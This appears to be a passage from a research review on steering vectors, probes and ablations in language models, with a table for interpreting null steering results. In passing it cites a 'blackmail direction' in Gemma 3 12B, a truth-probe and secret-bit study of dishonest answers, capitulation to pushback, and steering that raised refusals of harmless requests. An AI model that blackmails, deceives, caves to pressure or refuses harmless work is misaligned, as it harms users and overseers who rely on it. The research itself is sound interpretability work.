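Steering failed in only 3 of the 61 cases with a readable answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a vector for naming capital cities produced the right answer 88% of the time, although the logit lens placed that answer among the ten most likely tokens in at most 5.6% of unsteered cases. The steering scores are inflated because they are the best over many layers and steering strengths, but this selection cannot explain a gap of 82 points.

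A more flexible, nonlinear probe detected the answer in five of the ten cases that the logit lens missed. No decoder detected it in the other five, but a failed probe is also a null result, with many of the same possible explanations as failed steering. The comparison also involves two different things, since the vector may carry an instruction such as "name the capital", while the decoders are used to detect the answer, "Paris". The difference between prompts with and without examples is surely decodable, because the vector consists of that difference.

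Tiwari and colleagues found a direction that could be read and that also changed behaviour when ablated. The full direction of their truth probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and ablating it flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%, but this is a weak control because most features are inactive on any given prompt. The model did, however, still give valid answers throughout. As in the study of the secret bit, the effect was to bias the model towards one answer rather than to make it honest again. When the team removed the 16 features ranked highly for both the probe and the model, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way.

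*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* describes work in which Han and colleagues (2026) steered a model along a direction representing its welfare, meaning how well things are going relative to its goals. The steering changed the model's expressed sentiment, its confidence and how often it refused harmless requests.

### What makes a direction effective

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some readable directions work and others don't. For a small push, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately

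effect = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's next-token scores at all. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the words for the concept, so a negative value means that steering suppresses the concept. Responsiveness depends on P, the probability the model already gives those words, and equals

√(P(1 − P))

This is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. If the model is almost certain not to express a concept, a small push will therefore hardly change how likely it is to do so, even along a well-chosen direction.

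Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models, comparing situations in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. In a typical context, only the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of those available, had much influence on the output, and these directions changed with the context. A probe can easily pick a direction that lies mostly outside them.

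They then trained probes that could use only the influential directions. The median steering score, which combines how strongly the text expresses the concept with its fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Part of the gap between reading and steering therefore comes from how ordinary probes choose a direction. However, the restricted probes often did only about as well as the simpler mean-difference vectors. The result also concerns concepts that particular words express, and may not extend to behaviours such as giving in to pushback.

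### Interpreting a null result

A null result from steering has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model does not use the information | Remove the information, confirm that a new probe cannot find it, and run an equivalence test on the behaviour |
| Wrong layer, position or moment | Steer elsewhere, starting where the information first appears |
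| Dose too small, or large enough to break the model | Measure a range of doses relative to the activations, and check coherence |
| Behaviour too firmly settled to change | Measure logits, or use prompts on which the model is undecided |
| Other directions or layers carry the same information | Remove them together, or weaken the alternative route |
| Too few prompts or a poor measure | Compare the interval with a stated minimum, and include a positive control |

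The claim that a model does not use the information needs the most evidence, and none of the null results above establishes it. Liu's ablation reduced accuracy, the ablation in the truth-probe study left the bit readable, and Walsh and Barkett's positive control barely responded. A null result from adding a vector cannot establish the claim anyway, because the model might depend on the direction in ordinary runs and still not respond to more of it.

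The location and strength of the intervention are easier to investigate, but they can produce misleading successes as well as failures. Ablating the Gemma 3 12B blackmail direction at every layer eliminated blackmail only because it turned the output into gibberish. Any setting found by a wider search also has to work on data not used in that search.

Low statistical power is the easiest explanation to check, because it produces a wide confidence interval. Zero truthful answers in 1,000 trials rules out a rate above 0.3%, but zero in 20 would leave rates of up to 14% possible. For the capitulation ablation in Qwen 1.5B, the interval includes a reduction of nearly 6 points, which is larger than the estimated effect in the model where ablation worked. A null result is more useful when reported with the largest effect the data still allow, and with the layer, dose and prompts to which that limit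 applies.
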